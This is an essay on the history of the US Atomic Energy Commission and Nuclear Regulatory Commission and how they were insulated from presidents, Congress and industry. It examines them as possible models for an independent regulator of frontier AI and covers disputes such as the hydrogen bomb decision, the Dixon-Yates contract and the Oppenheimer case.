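# The Atomic Energy Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as Precedents for an Independent AI Regulator

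## What were these two agencies, and what does it mean to insulate a regulator?

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was the civilian agency that ran atomic energy in the United States, including weapons, from 1947 to January 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then took over its licensing and inspection of civilian reactors, and still does that job. The law founding each agency gave it five commissioners and limited the president's freedom to dismiss them. Because of that limit, the two agencies come up in arguments about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, as precedents for independent regulation of another dangerous technology.

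Atomic energy was a strategic technology because the same materials can be used for weapons and for electricity. Atoms of uranium-235 and plutonium split when neutrons strike them, and each split releases more neutrons. A reactor keeps this chain reaction steady and uses the heat to drive a turbine, while a bomb lets the reaction grow unchecked. Power reactors use much less enriched uranium than a bomb needs, but a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, and a uranium reactor makes plutonium as it runs. In 1946 only the United States had built a bomb, and Congress kept atomic energy in government hands. Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the AEC owned all fissionable material in the country and every plant able to make it in quantity, and companies could run those plants only as contractors. Even data on using the material for power counted as secret. The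 first AEC therefore had hardly any industry to regulate apart from itself.

The main dates since then:

- August 1946: Congress creates the AEC and puts civilians in charge of a programme that the Army had run during the war.
- August 1954: in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, Congress opens the way to commercial nuclear power. The AEC must now both encourage the industry and regulate its safety, a combination known as a dual mandate.
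- October 1974: Congress abolishes the AEC. Its regulatory work goes to the NRC, which opened on 19 January 1975 according to the agency's own account, *Our History*. Development and promotion go to a separate agency, later part of the Department of Energy (DOE).
- February and May 2025: President Trump signs two executive orders. One puts the rules of independent agencies under White House review, and the other directs an overhaul of the NRC.
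- June 2026: the Supreme Court rules in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that Congress may not shield the members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection, from dismissal at will.

### Insulation and its devices

An insulated agency is one whose decisions the law shields from day-to-day control by the president, Congress or the industry it regulates. A president can fire people, hold back money or rewrite draft rules. Congress can change the law or cut the budget. Companies exert influence more slowly, through such means as lobbying, the prospect of future jobs and a near monopoly on technical knowledge. When a regulator comes to favor the industry's interests in this way, political scientists call it capture. No single safeguard works against all three kinds of pressure, so Congress has usually combined several.

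The first way to insulate a regulator is to put several people in charge. Anyone who wants a decision from a five-member commission has to win over a majority of the members present, which is three if all five attend. The nuclear-policy analyst Adam Stein writes in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that Congress chose a commission to bring in a range of technical judgement and to keep licensing independent of industry. The NRC's statute (*Establishment and transfers* in the U.S. Code) gives each commissioner one vote and full access to information, and sets a quorum of three. The chairman has extra powers over staff and spending, but holds the chairmanship only as long as the president likes. A new president could always change the chairman on the first day, though the old chairman kept a seat and a vote.

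NRC commissioners also serve fixed five-year terms, staggered so that one ends each summer. On that schedule, a new president fills the third of the five seats about two and a half years after taking office. The staggered terms usefully delay a president's majority on the commission but don't prevent it.

Party balance is meant to make that majority less one-sided. The 1974 law allows no more than three NRC commissioners from one party. The AEC of 1946 had no such rule, although Congress wrote one for its own oversight committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. No more than five of the committee's nine members from each chamber could belong to the same party. But the NRC's cap does not reserve two seats for the opposition, so three commissioners from the president's party and two vacant seats would satisfy both the cap and the quorum.

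The other devices depend on for-cause removal, since a five-year term means little if the president can end it at any moment. In 1946 and again in 1974, Congress let the president remove a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Those grounds don't include disagreement with the president's policy, but they arguably include slowness, so presidents could have used the clause to exert some control over the commissioners it protected. Stein calculates that since 2019 the NRC's commissioners have taken an average of 270 days to vote on policies and rules from their staff, against internal limits of 18 to 60 days, but no administration tried to remove a commissioner for these delays.

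Funding is the weak point of both agencies. A regulator that could collect fees and spend them without outside approval would be hard to weaken through budget cuts. The AEC depended on annual appropriations from Congress. The NRC charges its licensees fees, but it can also spend only what Congress appropriates, and the president's budget office reviews its requests first.

Independent expert review works by making it embarrassing for a regulator to override the experts' objections. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of outside specialists, examines reactor safety and advises the NRC's commissioners in public. It has no veto, but commissioners who want to approve a doubtful design have to do so with the committee's objections on the record. The AEC of 1946 had a General Advisory Committee of nine civilians, which advised on materials, production and research but had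 no special duty to review reactor safety.

The last device is freedom from White House review of rules. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews ordinary departments' draft rules before publication, and presidents have used it since 1981 to change or delay rules they disliked. Until 2025, they largely exempted the independent commissions from this review.

Insulating a regulator does not stop Congress from legislating. Stein recounts that Congress forced the NRC to revoke a policy on risks the agency considered too small to regulate. The table compares the AEC and the NRC on each insulating device.

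| Device | AEC under the 1946 act | NRC in 1975 | NRC in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several commissioners | Five | Five | Five seats |
| Fixed, staggered terms | Five years (two for the founding members) | Five years (one to five for the founding members) | Unchanged on paper, but the president can probably end a term early |
| Party balance | None | At most three from one party | At most three from one party |
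| For-cause removal | Yes | Yes | Still in the statute, probably unenforceable |
| Separate budget | No | No | No, and the White House budget office may bar spending on particular activities |
| Independent expert review | In part: advice on science and production | Yes: the ACRS | Yes, with a narrower role on the way |
| Freedom from White House review of rules | Yes: OIRA did not exist | Yes: OIRA did not exist | No |

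The last column includes "probably" because the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter* concerned only one agency. The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), reads it as likely to end for-cause removal protection at any commission that issues binding regulations, judges cases or sues in the government's name. The NRC does at least the first two. The National Law Review notes that Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent lists the NRC among the agencies whose protection is now in doubt. Before the ruling, in June 2025, the White House dismissed NRC Commissioner Christopher Hanson, whose term ran to 2029.

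The entries on money and rules come from Trump's February order, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), which required independent agencies to send their significant rules to OIRA and let the budget office adjust their spending to fit his priorities. The NRC appears to be complying, since a final NRC rule of October 2026 has a section on the review procedure as Trump amended it.

The ACRS is a more gradual case. The May 2025 order cut the committee to the statutory minimum and directed its licensing reviews towards "truly novel or noteworthy" issues (White House, 2025). The NRC announced a rule to that effect on 12 November 2026 (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026), and it appeared in the Federal Register five days later (Bureaucracy Times, *Federal Register Watch*, 2026). The rule takes effect 75 days after publication,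 at the end of January 2027, unless significant adverse comments arrive.

### How a reactor gets its licence

The devices matter because of the decisions they protect, and the NRC's central decision is whether a reactor may be built and run. A company traditionally needs a construction permit before it builds a reactor and an operating licence before it starts running it, though it can also apply for both at once in a combined licence. Either way, several groups handle the application.

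NRC staff check the design and the site against the regulations, write a safety evaluation and an environmental one, and send the commissioners a recommendation. The legal test is whether the plant gives "adequate protection" to public health and safety. Congress left the agency to decide how much protection is adequate. In a 1968 case that Stein quotes, a federal appeals judge called the scheme "virtually unique" in how much it left to the regulator's discretion.

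The ACRS conducts its own review and reports to the commissioners separately from the staff. There are also two kinds of hearing. In the first, the commissioners question the staff and the applicant. The second, a contested hearing, takes place only if an outside party, such as a neighbour or an environmental group, raises a specific objection, called a contention. Contested hearings often took years, partly because they waited for the staff to finish its review. Under a rule the NRC announced on 30 October 2026, a hearing starts as soon as practicable after the agency admits a contention, while the technical review is still going on (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). The agency sorts cases into three tracks by complexity and aims to finish most in about a year.

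Finally the commissioners vote, and a majority of those present decides. According to Stein, neither the staff nor the president can issue a reactor licence in their place. The commissioners also may not refuse a licence to a reactor that meets the requirements, so the process protects the applicant as well as the public from a biased commission.

The NRC keeps supervising a plant after issuing its permit. In January 1983 Congress directed the agency to station at least one resident inspector at every plant more than 15 per cent built.

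Several of these steps are changing. In its fact sheet on the May 2025 order, *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the White House announced an 18-month deadline for decisions on construction and operating licences. Patel (2026) reported in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* that the agency had proposed a 553-page rewrite of its licensing rules.

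### Why insulate a regulator, and why not

The simplest reason to insulate a regulator is continuity. An initial reactor licence can run for forty years, or ten presidential terms, and a safety standard is of little use if it changes with each election. Another reason is expertise, since judging whether a cooling system will work in an accident takes specialists, who need to be able to give an unwelcome answer. Stein describes the danger as pressure to complete a project when the safety evaluation is unfinished or unfavourable. A politician who wants the plant open gets credit when it opens, while any accident will probably happen under someone else.

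The third reason is what economists call credible commitment, meaning that people trust a promise more when the person making it cannot easily take it back. A president can promise investors fair treatment and promise people living near a plant that nobody will cut corners, but neither promise binds the next president. A commission whose members serve fixed terms and are protected from removal binds later presidents a little. That is of some use both to investors, who worry about an anti-nuclear administration, and to neighbours, who worry about a pro-nuclear one.

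Sotomayor used similar reasoning in her dissent in *Slaughter*, where managing nuclear energy is her first example of work that should be kept away from partisan politics. Frank Pallone, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, had made much the same argument after Hanson's dismissal. *Trump firing of NRC commissioner jars agency's leadership*, an E&E News article, quotes his statement that Congress wanted the NRC "insulated from the whims of any president".

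The standard objection is that insulation weakens democratic accountability. If unelected commissioners write binding rules and the president cannot dismiss them, voters who dislike the rules cannot vote out anyone responsible for them. Trump made this argument in the February 2025 order, and Chief Justice John Roberts gave it constitutional force in *Slaughter*. The majority added that agencies free of the president often become more subservient to Congress instead. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but was uneasy about its consequences. Congress gave these agencies broad powers to make rules and judge cases, perhaps only because it thought their leaders were protected from dismissal, and the president now controls those powers too.

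Stein thinks both camps exaggerate how independent the NRC ever was. Presidents choose the commissioners, senators confirm them, and administrations have long used appointments to make regulation stricter or looser. He cares more about the agency's staff and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) than about the commissioners' independence from the White House. He has a point, but commissioners can overrule the staff or change the agency's policies, so a president who can dismiss commissioners at will can also influence the people below them.

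The objection is stronger for some decisions than for others. How much risk a community should bear in exchange for electricity is a question of values, and five appointees have no better claim to answer it than an elected government does. The objection is weaker for factual questions that an election cannot settle, such as whether a particular pressure vessel will crack. Designing a regulator is difficult because applying the "adequate protection" standard means answering both kinds of question at once.

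## Why did Congress give atomic energy to a civilian commission in 1946?

In August 1945 the Army owned the atomic bomb and the plants that made its explosive, and it held most of the knowledge about both. Its Manhattan Project relied on wartime powers that could not last long into peacetime, so another body had to take over. Congress chose a civilian commission after nearly ten months of argument, largely because scientists who had worked on the bomb persuaded the public that the War Department's plan would leave officers in charge. The scientists also complained that the plan made the commission too independent of the president.

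### The War Department's bill

Planning began before Hiroshima. In May 1945 Secretary of War Henry Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise President Truman on the bomb and on what should follow it. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, General Kenneth Royall and a private lawyer, William Marbury, worked with the committee on a bill. Notes from an Interim Committee meeting about the draft show two concerns that recurred over the next year. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought some commissioners should have military experience, though they need not represent the services. James Conant, the president of Harvard, disliked the proposed commission's sweeping powers over research. He wanted university laboratories to be free to experiment with quantities below a set limit.

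Truman endorsed the bill on 3 October 1945. Its sponsors were Representative Andrew May of Kentucky, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado. According to the Congressional Record (1945), the Senate left Johnson's bill on the table instead of sending it to a committee.

May moved faster and allowed one day of hearings, on 9 October. Secretary of War Robert Patterson urged May's committee to act quickly. According to a press caption from that day, kept by the Truman Library (1945), Patterson argued that atomic energy was too big for any one agency and that the War Department wanted to be relieved of it. He may well have meant it, but the odd design of the commission in the bill gave the critics good reason for suspicion.

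The May-Johnson bill put nine part-time commissioners above a full-time administrator and deputy. Because the commissioners would have met only occasionally, they would have depended on the administrator to tell them what the agency was doing. The bill also allowed military officers to hold both full-time posts in some circumstances, so the Army could legally have kept running the programme under a civilian board. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that Groves defended part-time service by arguing that it would attract more eminent people. That is plausible, but commissioners with other jobs would have been poorly placed to overrule a full-time general.

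Scientists disagreed about the bill. Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer found it acceptable, but many of their colleagues at the Chicago laboratory and at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, did not (Atomic Archive). Edward Condon, Leo Szilard and Harold Urey called the single day of hearings a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". Szilard and others went to Washington to lobby and founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had a small office and one secretary. They found allies in much larger organizations, including the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations.

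May relented and held a second day of hearings on 18 October. Szilard and the physicist Herbert Anderson testified that the bill would keep young scientists out of the field. Under the bill's secrecy rules, a researcher who shared atomic information risked five years in prison or a fine of up to $100,000. Edward Levi, a Chicago law professor who helped the scientists, objected more broadly that the government could not support a bill that amounted to "a judgement as to how research can be best carried out", as quoted by the Nuclear Museum.

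### Who would control the commission?

The fight is usually remembered as civilians against the military, but it was also about the president's authority over the commission. The Chicago and Oak Ridge scientists complained in a petition that neither the commission nor the administrator would be responsible to "the President or any other authority". They added that the secrecy rules would leave both "virtually immune from outside criticism or review", since the agency could classify whatever embarrassed it.

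Truman's advisers also objected that the bill put the commission beyond presidential control. Atomic Archive says the affected agencies approved the draft before Truman endorsed it, but the National WWII Museum reports that the Bureau of the Budget and other departments had not cleared it. John Snyder, who ran the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, gave Truman a list of the bill's faults, including its neglect of research into peaceful uses. Truman then withdrew his support.

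Critics of the bill that lost thought it would make the commission too independent. They wanted civilians in charge, but they also wanted those civilians to be accountable to someone. This history is hard to reconcile with the claim that Congress took a dangerous technology out of politics in 1946.

The Senate had meanwhile set up a Special Committee on Atomic Energy under Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat. Its members spent much of November and December learning nuclear physics, with Condon as their adviser. On 20 December McMahon introduced his own bill, S. 1717, which was referred to the committee he chaired (Congressional Record, 1945). The bill would have put five full-time civilian commissioners in control of both the production of fissile material and the weapons, and given the armed forces very little role. Groves opposed it for that reason and because he considered its security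 weak.

In a letter to McMahon dated 1 February 1946, Truman called for a commission of full-time civilians, though former officers could serve (Truman Library, 1946). He preferred three members because larger boards had proved unwieldy. He wanted the government to own and produce all fissile material because he thought the drawbacks of a monopoly were small compared with the danger of letting anyone else have it. He did not mention how long commissioners should serve or on what grounds a president could dismiss them.

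### Spies, generals and the conference committee

That same month, while McMahon's committee was still working on his bill, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected the previous September with papers that exposed the spying, some of it against the atomic project. The news helped those who thought the bill too relaxed about secrets. Time's *All Over Again* describes five months of argument in the committee. The senators agreed only that the United States should keep the atomic secret, although scientists kept telling them there was no secret to guard.

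The scientists had fought the May-Johnson bill partly over its five-year prison terms, but the final Act's penalties were much harsher. A person who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment if a jury recommended it. Someone without that intent could still face ten years in prison if they had reason to believe the disclosure would harm the country. In *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry for The President and the Bomb, Alex Wellerstein counts these penalties among the late changes that thwarted some of the scientists' aims.

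The armed forces also regained some influence over atomic energy. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, proposed an amendment that led to the Military Liaison Committee. The Secretaries of War and the Navy chose its members, and the commission had to consult it on every matter that the committee itself considered relevant to military applications. If the committee objected to something the commission had done or failed to do, it could complain to the two secretaries. Either secretary could then take the complaint to the president, whose decision was final.

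The military had a right to information and a right of appeal, but no vote. The House passed a version that gave it one by putting a military representative on the commission. The encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gives the House vote, on 20 July, as 265 to 79. Time reported that in conference the senators, led by Vandenberg, insisted on an all-civilian commission until the House backed down. Vandenberg wanted officers to be able to object to the commission's decisions but not to take part in making them.

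The conference also argued over patents. Eugene Millikin, a Colorado Republican, spoke for ninety minutes in favour of the Senate's strict limits on private patents. Byron Miller, who had helped write the law, recalled the speech with approval in a 1948 article. Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition* quotes that article but judges Millikin much less favourably.

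Truman signed the Act on 1 August 1946. The table sets the War Department's bill beside what Truman asked for and what Congress passed.

| Question | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | Truman's letter, February 1946 | Final Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Nine, part-time | Preferably three, full-time | Five, full-time |
| Serving officers | Could be administrator or deputy in some circumstances | None on the commission | One reserved post, as head of the weapons division |
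| Control by the president | Critics said the commission would answer to nobody | Removal not mentioned | Removal only for stated faults, but the president decides how much fissile material and how many weapons to make |
| Patents | Commission holds those on fissile material | None in the government's field, compulsory licensing elsewhere | Much as Truman asked |

### A protected commission under a powerful president

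Congress did not use the word "civilian" in the Act's clause on commissioners. It seems to have relied on an 1870 law that barred military officers on the active list from civil office, and it waived that law only for the director of the Division of Military Application. It also barred commissioners from holding any other job, which ruled out the eminent part-time commissioners Groves had favored.

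Contrary to the general direction of the previous autumn's complaints, Congress let the president remove commissioners only for cause, using the formula that had covered the Federal Trade Commission since 1914. But the same Act gave him direct control over much of what the commission did. At least once a year he had to determine how much fissile material it would produce. It could make bombs only with his express consent, renewed every year, and he could order it to hand weapons or material to the armed forces.

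The president also chose the general manager, who ran the agency from day to day. Congress allowed the commissioners only to make recommendations about appointing or removing the manager, and it gave the post no for-cause protection. The president could not easily fire the five commissioners, but he set the agency's main output himself. The AEC of 1946 was therefore much less independent on weapons than its removal clause suggests.

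Civilian control initially affected who held the weapons. Wellerstein notes that under Truman the AEC kept custody of almost the entire stockpile because the administration feared that the military might use the weapons prematurely. Starting under Eisenhower, the armed forces took custody of nearly all of them.

### An owner with hardly anyone to regulate

The commission had broad powers outside the weapons programme. The government had a monopoly on fissile material and the plants that produced it, and Congress imposed looser controls on uranium ore. A private company could mine uranium, but nobody could sell or deliver more than trivial amounts of the mined ore without a licence. The government also reserved the uranium in public lands for itself, and the commission could guarantee a price to anyone who found new deposits.

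In principle, the Act allowed private use of atomic energy. Before the commission could license any industrial use, it had to report to the president on the likely social, political, economic and international effects. The president then sent the report to Congress, and the commission had to wait until Congress had been in session for ninety days. A larger obstacle was that the commission could not license an activity that produced fissile material as a by-product, except in narrow cases such as research. Because uranium reactors make plutonium, this rule all but excluded private nuclear power stations until Congress removed it in 1954.

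The rules for researchers were more generous, and close to what Conant had wanted. The commission had to distribute enough fissile material for "widespread independent research", provided that no applicant received enough for a bomb. Laboratories could also own production facilities too small to make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time.

Congress put information under the same kind of control. "Restricted data" meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material for power, except what the commission decided was safe to publish. Such data was secret from the moment it existed, whoever had thought of it, until the commission released it, whereas most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Anyone who needed access had to pass an FBI investigation. Congress also barred exchanges of information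 with other countries about industrial uses until it was satisfied that international safeguards worked. The restrictions caused a rift with Britain, which had contributed technology and people to the wartime project.

Congress set three rules for atomic patents. It abolished patents on inventions useful only in producing fissile material or in weapons, cancelled existing ones with compensation, and required inventors to report new discoveries to the commission. Other atomic patents remained valid but could not be used to stop anyone from doing research. If a civilian invention was essential to the field, the commission could open it to every licensee in return for a reasonable royalty, and courts could not block this.

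Safety was a small part of the 1946 Act. Its opening section listed five major programmes, covering private research, control of information, federal research, control of fissile material and administration, but none for regulation to protect the public. The commission could set whatever safety standards it considered "necessary or desirable", and it had to write safety rules and frequent inspections into its production contracts. But the contractors ran the commission's own plants, with its money, to meet production levels that the president had set. The commission therefore employed the inspectors and would also have to slow its own production to fix the problems they found.

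The first AEC is therefore a limited precedent for regulating private companies. It had no licensees with lobbyists and shareholders, and it had little need for licensing hearings. It was closer to a state-owned arms manufacturer with a research budget than to a regulator, and it was independent mostly from the Army.

### Who watched the commission?

Ordinary oversight of a secret monopoly is difficult because newspapers cannot report on restricted data and there are no competitors to complain. Congress assigned oversight to two bodies, the General Advisory Committee and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

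The General Advisory Committee met at least four times a year. The president appointed its members for six-year terms, longer than the commissioners' terms, and they chose their own chairman. They could give the commissioners a second opinion on technical questions, but Congress gave them no power to enforce it.

The Joint Committee was much stronger. The commission had to keep the committee's eighteen members "fully and currently informed", whether or not they asked for information. The committee could issue subpoenas and hire its own experts. Every bill in either chamber that was mainly about atomic energy went to the committee, so the people who supervised the commission also wrote its laws.

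There was a good case in 1946 for creating the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Most members of Congress would not be told the programme's secrets, so at least a few had to know enough to object. The danger was that the committee's eighteen members would come to think of the programme as their own, and hardly anyone else in Congress would know enough to contradict them. Congress had also left the commissioners exposed to the committee's displeasure, though it had protected them from the president's.

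### The first tests of fixed terms

The commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947, before the Senate had confirmed any of its members. Truman had chosen David Lilienthal as chairman. Lilienthal had previously headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. The other four members were the physicist Robert Bacher, the former securities regulator Sumner Pike, the editor William Waymack, and Lewis Strauss, a financier who had been a rear admiral in the naval reserve. Truman later insisted that he had ignored party affiliation when he picked them.

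Republicans had just won control of Congress, and Lilienthal's record at the TVA made him an obvious target at his confirmation hearings. But his most persistent opponent was a Democrat, Kenneth McKellar of Tennessee, who had fought him for years over the TVA and now tried to tie him to communism. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the commission, lists about 25 days of hearings between 27 January and 4 March. The Senate confirmed Lilienthal on 9 April by 50 votes to 31. During those first months, the commissioners responsible for the country's atomic weapons did not know whether they would keep their jobs.

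A second test followed within about a year. Congress had set the terms of all five founding members to end on 1 August 1948, with staggered terms to follow. In April 1948 Truman renominated all five, for terms of one to five years. Republican leaders, who expected to win the White House that November, refused to let the Senate vote. Instead, they passed a bill extending the existing terms by two years, arguing that debating the nominations would cause a harmful controversy.

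Truman signed the bill extending the commissioners' terms on 3 July, with obvious irritation. If he had vetoed it, he could have made only temporary appointments. He complained in his *Statement by the President Upon Signing Bill Extending the Terms* (1948) that the Republicans had given the programme "an aura of uncertainty and of partisan politics". He also argued that if senators really doubted the commissioners were fit to serve, it made no sense to keep them in office for two more years. Secrecy made his case harder to argue in public, since he could not fully reveal what the commissioners had achieved.

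The extension was short, but it undid the staggering of the commissioners' terms. On the original schedule, one term would have ended each summer from 1949 to 1953, so a president who took office in January 1949 would have had to wait until August 1951 to fill a third of the five seats. With the extension, all five terms ended in the summer of 1950, so a new president could have replaced the entire commission after about eighteen months in office. Truman won the election, so the appointments remained with him.

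No president tried to dismiss anyone in either case, so the for-cause clause was never tested. The pressure came from the Senate, which could hold up a confirmation or let a term lapse without accusing a commissioner of any fault. At least one observer thought this pressure was affecting the commission's decisions. In the spring of 1948 Louis Ridenour, a dean at the University of Illinois who had campaigned for McMahon's bill, wrote Lilienthal an angry letter about the commission's failure to lead on research. His explanation, quoted by Hewlett and Duncan, was that the commissioners were reluctant to do anything "unpalatable to ultraconservative members of the Congress or of the armed forces".

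## Could the Atomic Energy Commission resist presidents and Congress?

No president ever dismissed a member of the AEC. In the two biggest disputes of its first decade, over the hydrogen bomb and over a power contract for Memphis, most commissioners opposed the course the president chose, but the agency carried it out both times. In a third case, the commission used its own powers against its most famous adviser. Meanwhile, a congressional committee was gaining a degree of control over the agency that no president had.

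### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected. According to Time's *THE ATOM*, Commissioner Lewis Strauss sent Lilienthal a memo on 5 October urging an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, known as the "Super". He also asked for advice from the commission's General Advisory Committee. In a hydrogen bomb, a fission bomb ignites a much larger charge of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, and designers can keep adding more to make the explosion bigger.

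The committee met at the end of October under Robert Oppenheimer, with eight of its nine members present. All eight opposed a crash programme. In the same report, the General Advisory Committee (1949) questioned whether the country was producing enough fissile material, so its members did not object to atomic weapons in general. Six members wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. In Oppenheimer's *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* (1949), they argued that using it would mean "a decision to slaughter a vast number of civilians". Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi would have renounced it only if the Soviet Union did the same.

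The commissioners split three to two over whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, but Lilienthal's *Memorandum for the President by the United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1949) records that all five agreed on the technical facts. The bomb would be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, would take at least three years to develop, and had a better than even chance of working. They also agreed that by 1956 it might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy in retaliation, compared with making more fission bombs.

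Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth recommended against building the hydrogen bomb. Lilienthal thought it would add nothing to American strength and would persuade much of the world that the country had given up on peace. Strauss and Gordon Dean, a lawyer, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control first, and to build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. Dean mainly worried that a public renunciation might hand the Soviet Union a monopoly.

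The commission normally decided on new types of weapon itself, after consulting the Defense Department. This time the commissioners told Truman that the decision was his, but insisted on giving him more than technical advice. Most of their disagreement was about diplomacy and morale, on which they had no special authority, as Smyth admitted about himself.

After further advice from Lilienthal and the Secretaries of State and Defense, Truman announced his decision on 31 January 1950. The Nuclear Museum quotes his statement that he had directed the AEC to continue work on all atomic weapons, including the "so-called hydrogen or superbomb". Lilienthal, who had already decided to resign, left two weeks later. In July Truman personally wrote to the president of DuPont, which later built the new production plant in South Carolina. The first full-scale test followed in November 1952.

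This is hard to call a failure of insulation. An elected president should decide whether to build a weapon of that size, and the 1946 Act barred the commission from making any bomb without his consent. Protected terms also did some good, because they let three commissioners tell Truman in writing that they disagreed without risking their jobs.

Expert review worked less well. Overruling the experts did not embarrass Truman, because hardly anyone knew he had done it. Lilienthal, Pike and Smyth had asked him to explain the issue to the public, but the advisory committee's report stayed secret until the 1970s, so he never had to answer its arguments.

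Congress pushed for the bomb. By early November a subcommittee of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had returned from the laboratories at Berkeley and Los Alamos wanting a programme at the highest priority. Brien McMahon, the Joint Committee's chairman, planned to call the full committee together within weeks, and the commissioners gave this as a reason for Truman to decide quickly. McMahon had fought in 1946 to put civilians in charge of atomic energy. He was now pressing the commissioners to build a much larger bomb, which most of them did not want.

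### The Dixon-Yates contract, 1954–55

The second dispute was about electricity. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, supplied the AEC's plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Paducah, Kentucky. It also wanted to build a power station for the Memphis area. President Eisenhower preferred to leave power stations to private companies and local governments, so his administration refused to fund the station.

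In December 1953 Eisenhower's budget director, Joseph Dodge, suggested to Strauss, then the AEC's chairman, that the AEC contract with a private company for new power so that the TVA could use the electricity it had been sending to Paducah. Two utility executives, Edgar Dixon and Eugene Yates, proposed a plant at West Memphis, Arkansas. It would deliver electricity to the TVA near Memphis, some 200 miles from Paducah, and the AEC would pay for it. Even Dixon thought it would be more logical for the TVA to sign the contract, according to the Court of Claims in *Mississippi Valley Generating Co. v. United States* (1959).

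On 3 March 1954 Strauss wrote to Dodge that the commission was divided over using its contracting authority in this way, and that "higher authority" would presumably decide. Accounts usually put the split at three to two against the contract, with Smyth, Thomas Murray and Eugene Zuckert opposing Strauss and Joseph Campbell. On 16 June, with Eisenhower's approval, the Budget Bureau instructed the AEC to negotiate. Two weeks later the agency told the companies that their offer was a satisfactory basis for a contract.

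Senators Albert Gore, Wayne Morse and Clinton Anderson held the Senate floor for days that July to oppose the instruction, The Charlotte News (1954) reported. They had a decent argument from the statute that the president could not give it. Congress had given the commission the power to make contracts, and where it wanted the president to decide something, such as how many bombs to make, it had written that into the law. There was also little point in protecting commissioners from dismissal if the Budget Bureau could tell them what to sign.

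The administration could reply that the AEC was part of the executive branch, that the president was responsible for the government's power policy as a whole, and that the commission's own chairman had referred the question upwards. The removal clause doesn't settle the matter, because defying the order might have been neglect of duty only if the order was lawful. The commissioners complied, so no court had to decide whether it was.

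Democrats also argued that the AEC had no statutory authority to make such a contract, whoever gave the order (Time). Congress addressed that objection in August with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which allowed the AEC to buy electricity to replace what the TVA supplied but required it to submit such contracts to the Joint Committee for thirty days. The committee could waive the waiting period, and its Republican majority did so in November. Democrats won control of Congress in that month's elections, and in January the committee's new Democratic majority voted to withdraw the waiver.

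The AEC's staff helped lower the price of the contract, but the three commissioners who opposed it did not stop it. In March 1954, AEC and TVA analysts calculated that the companies' first offer would cost $7 million or $8 million a year more than the plant the TVA wanted to build. In April the companies made a lower offer, which cut the basic annual charge from about $9.6 million to $8.8 million. By the time the AEC signed on 11 November, Zuckert's term had ended and Smyth had resigned, so Murray was the only opponent left.

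The city of Memphis finally stopped the plan in July 1955, when its mayor, Frank Tobey, told Eisenhower that the city would build its own power station, and Eisenhower announced that he would cancel the contract (Time). That November the AEC told the company that there had never been a valid contract, because Adolphe Wenzell, an officer of the investment bank First Boston, had advised the Budget Bureau on the project while his bank stood to help finance it. The company sued for its costs and won in the Court of Claims, which did not object to the government hiring Wenzell but saw something "essentially cynical" in the government later using him as a reason to escape the contract. The Supreme Court, in *United States v. Mississippi Valley Generating Co* (1961), reversed that decision because of Wenzell's conflict of interest. It did not rule on whether Eisenhower could instruct the commission.

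### The Oppenheimer case, 1954

While the AEC was preparing to negotiate with Dixon and Yates, its five commissioners were also deciding whether Oppenheimer could still see atomic secrets. His term on the General Advisory Committee had ended in 1952, but he remained a consultant. In November 1953 William Borden, until recently the Joint Committee's staff director, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret information, and in December the AEC's general manager sent him a letter of charges.

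Most of the charges against Oppenheimer concerned communist friends and relatives before and during the war. A more serious charge was that he had lied to security officers about a wartime approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence, and he admitted the lie. But the letter also listed his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, including the allegation that he had kept discouraging the project after Truman's decision. The security case against him therefore included advice he had given in confidence as chairman of an advisory committee.

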